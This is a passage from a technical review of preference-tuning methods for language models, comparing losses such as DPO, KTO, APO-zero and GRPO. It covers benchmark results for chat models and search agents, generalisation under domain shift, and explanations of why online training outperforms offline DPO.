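| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the rejected answer | The model's own | −1.68 | +0.79 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| A stronger model's | The model's own | −6.94 | −5.21 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

No loss was best on all four datasets. APO-zero scored higher than paired KTO on each of them, but on a later version of the test, paired KTO did better on the last dataset, averaging 0.5 points above the starting model while APO-zero averaged 12.0 points below it. The KTO paper's ablation, in which removing z₀ lowered the scores, is therefore not enough to show whether the KL term helps.

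D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the best loss depends on whether the accepted answers are better than what the model already writes. In the first dataset, about 80% of the accepted answers came from weaker models, and APO-down did best. If the accepted answers are worse than the model's own, any method that aims to estimate their distribution will make the model worse, even if the estimate is perfect.

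Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each loss much more thoroughly, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. They compared four pair losses with four that score each answer separately, all on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had these win rates on Arena-Hard, up from 2.6% after SFT:

| Pair loss | Win rate | Single-answer loss | Win rate |
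|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0% | APO-zero | 17.3% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | ASFT | 13.5% |

Every pair loss beat every single-answer loss. If the grouping made no difference, the probability of this split would be 1 in 70. The split was the same with Mistral 7B. With a 3-billion-parameter model the results were mixed, and on the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%. The single-answer group did not include KTO, BCO or PIPA-N, although it did include APO-zero, which is close to KTO.

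Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that single-answer losses waste some of the model's capacity. If all the answers to a prompt have high log-ratios, a single-answer loss pushes down the rejected answer's log-ratio even when it is already well below the accepted answer's. A pair loss does not change when all the log-ratios shift equally, which leaves more capacity for the difficult pairs. Learning the share of accepted answers for each prompt, as PIPA does, could offset the same shifts. If this explanation is right, doing so should help single-answer losses, but none of the single-answer losses tested included a learned share.

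Tuning β also made a large difference. ASFT, a single-answer loss based on the odds of writing an answer, originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.3 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. PIPA has no β either, so adding and tuning one may improve on its published scores.

### KTO and DPO in search agents

For the *Bathys* agents, Chen and colleagues trained KTO and DPO from one pool of recorded searches, some by their own agents and some by stronger models. For DPO, they paired well-supported searches with failed ones. The table shows accuracy on the 200 BrowseComp questions:

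| Training | 9B agent | 27B agent |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.5% | 65.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.5% | 63.5% |
| SFT, then KTO | 57.0% | 66.5% |

KTO's lead over DPO is 15 questions for the smaller agent and six for the larger one. The standard error of such a difference is about ten questions if the two scores are independent, so the results are at most weak evidence that KTO is better. Chen and colleagues kept KTO, but note that their comparison changes both the loss and the data format.

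KTO also raised the share of searches that timed out, from 9.5% to 20.0% for the smaller agent and from 15.5% to 26.0% for the larger one, even though timeouts counted as undesirable. Chen and colleagues link this to the agents' acquired preference for self-checking. Searches averaged more than 50 rounds, so one label for a whole search gives little indication of which rounds to cut.

In *OffSeeker*, by contrast, DPO improved an 8-billion-parameter research agent on all six benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.5% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and from 24.2% to 26.6% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. Gains on the other four benchmarks were between 1.0 and 2.2 points. The roughly 21,000 pairs all came from the agent's own attempts, whereas *Bathys* also used searches by stronger models. This difference may explain why DPO helped only in *OffSeeker*. Because *OffSeeker*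 has no KTO version, its results show that pairs can work for such agents but not that they work better than single labels.

### Training on one kind of prompt and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles as well. They also tried an online method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. GPT-5-nano compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. Llama 3.1 8B had these win rates:

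| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO beat KTO on both Reddit posts and news articles. On news, GRPO scored less than a point above DPO. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise that the offline methods scored about 30 points lower on news than on Reddit, while GRPO dropped less than four. GRPO's drop was small mostly because its Reddit score was already low. By one measure, summaries of the same text differed about half as much in meaning after DPO (0.24) as after SFT (0.46), which fits the analysis of DPO as a loss that overshoots the distribution of accepted answers.

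Training on better summaries helped more than adding DPO or KTO. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model summarise news articles, then used its summaries as accepted answers and the original summaries as rejected answers. SFT on the accepted summaries alone reached 83.4% on news. Adding KTO gave 83.0% and adding DPO gave 78.5%, so using the rejected summaries as well did not improve the result.

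KTO did better than DPO in a test of safety, but only without SFT. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B on requests about cybercrime, tested it on requests about violence, and measured the share of answers that a moderation program did not flag. Without SFT, KTO scored 76.5% and DPO 58.1%. After SFT on both kinds of request, KTO scored 65.0% and DPO 65.7%. KTO's advantage in the KTO paper also largely depended on skipping SFT.

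### Which prior constraint held

The likelihood account involves the format of the data, the share of accepted answers and the reference model. The clearest evidence on format outside *PIPA* is still the KTO paper's test with one answer per prompt, because *Bathys* changed the format and the loss together and the other comparisons started from paired data.

Paired data also fixes the share of accepted answers at one half for every prompt. The comparisons therefore did not test the single-answer losses on data where that share varies with prompt difficulty, which is where learning the share should help most.

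None of these studies changed the reference model to make a constraint true or false. The four datasets of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do differ in whether a constraint holds, though not by design. When the starting model wrote both answers, the accepted and rejected answers together followed the reference model, as PIPA-M assumes. In the last dataset, the starting model wrote every rejected answer and a stronger model independently wrote every accepted one, which is the process the *PIPA* theorem assumes for DPO.

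SFT is already efficient under that constraint and was the best method on this dataset, with an average change of +0.49 points on the first version of the test and +2.73 on the second. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the datasets also differ in answer quality and DPO used a β of 0.1, at which it overshoots. The experiment in *PIPA* with retrained reference models remains the only deliberate test of the theory.

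### Why training on new answers can do better

RLHF's advantage over DPO is odd, because both start from the same preferences. The reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the pairs, and the new answers that RLHF generates add no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods produce the same model under ideal conditions.

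RLHF and DPO maximise the same likelihood, RLHF over the rewards that a reward model can represent and DPO over those that a language model can express as log-ratios. If these two sets of rewards are identical, the best reward is the same for both methods. The reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF then only converts this reward into the language model that DPO would have found directly. The proof relies on the assumptions of perfect optimisation and a language model that can represent the solution.

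To see where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for offline and online training. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the original preferences ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries, and the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

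They then tested several possible explanations for the benefit of online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the benefit didn't seem to come from having more examples. Online training still helped when all the original summaries came from one model, which suggests the benefit didn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data. Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a difference in penalty couldn't explain the gap either.

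The explanation they favour is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple reward from fewer examples, and the second stage then searches only the language models that are optimal for some simple reward. RLHF therefore maximises the likelihood over a smaller set of models than DPO does, so it needs less data. DPO can't narrow its search in this way because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token's part has to reflect how well the answer is likely to turn out, which is as hard to learn as writing. With unlimited data, the advantage of RLHF should disappear.

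Swamy and colleagues tested this by making judging and writing about equally difficult. In one experiment, the summaries were only two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In another, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A judge has to know the human summary to apply this score, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training did not raise the score. The model could still improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

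*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives theoretical support for a similar idea. Fitting a reward model can require far fewer examples than DPO when the reward depends on only a few of many possible features.

### A reply about verification and wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that DPO's implicit reward usually ranks new answers less accurately than a separate reward model, but they dispute that this is because the model must also learn to write answers. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if training makes correct answers at most e^(δ/β) times as likely, which is a factor of 2.7 when δ and β both equal 1. With those values, a model that produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to rank all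 answers correctly and still produce a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

They confirmed this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter language model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the same language model generated no correct routes.

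Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward depends too heavily on exact wording. Raising it for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase, because the paraphrase consists of different tokens. They trained both implicit rewards and separate reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The separate reward model was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but the implicit reward did as well or better on maths and code.

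This is strong evidence against the claim that an implicit reward has to learn to generate text before it can evaluate it. Simple rewards may still need less data, since the puzzle experiment didn't compare how many examples each kind of reward required. The wording explanation could also account for both of Swamy and colleagues' tests. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so sensitivity to wording would do little harm in either case.

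### How new the answers need to be

The model doesn't have to write new answers at every training step to gain most of the benefit. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. A program checked the maths solutions, and an existing reward model scored the answers to general requests:

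| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of the improvement from online training on the first two tests and a quarter on the third. Updating the copy of the model that generates responses only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as updating it every step. The choice of loss mattered less, since online DPO and GRPO had similar scores in maths. Zhao and colleagues note that online preference training is still limited by what the model can produce.

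These results don't test Swamy and colleagues' explanation. Swamy and colleagues trained their reward model on the same preferences they used for offline training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the program or reward model judged every new answer, so the online methods had more information to learn from.

Online training can also fail to help. Chen and colleagues tried three online methods, each starting from the 27B *Bathys* agent trained with KTO. Two of them slightly lowered its BrowseComp accuracy, to 66.0% and 64.0%. The third, which corrects for the way long searches are split into segments, produced the agent's large final gain but lowered its accuracy on the Chinese version of the benchmark from 75.8% to 72.0%.

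Online reinforcement learning can also be expensive and slow for agents that search the web. In a trial for *OffSeeker*, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. OffSeeker scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three.
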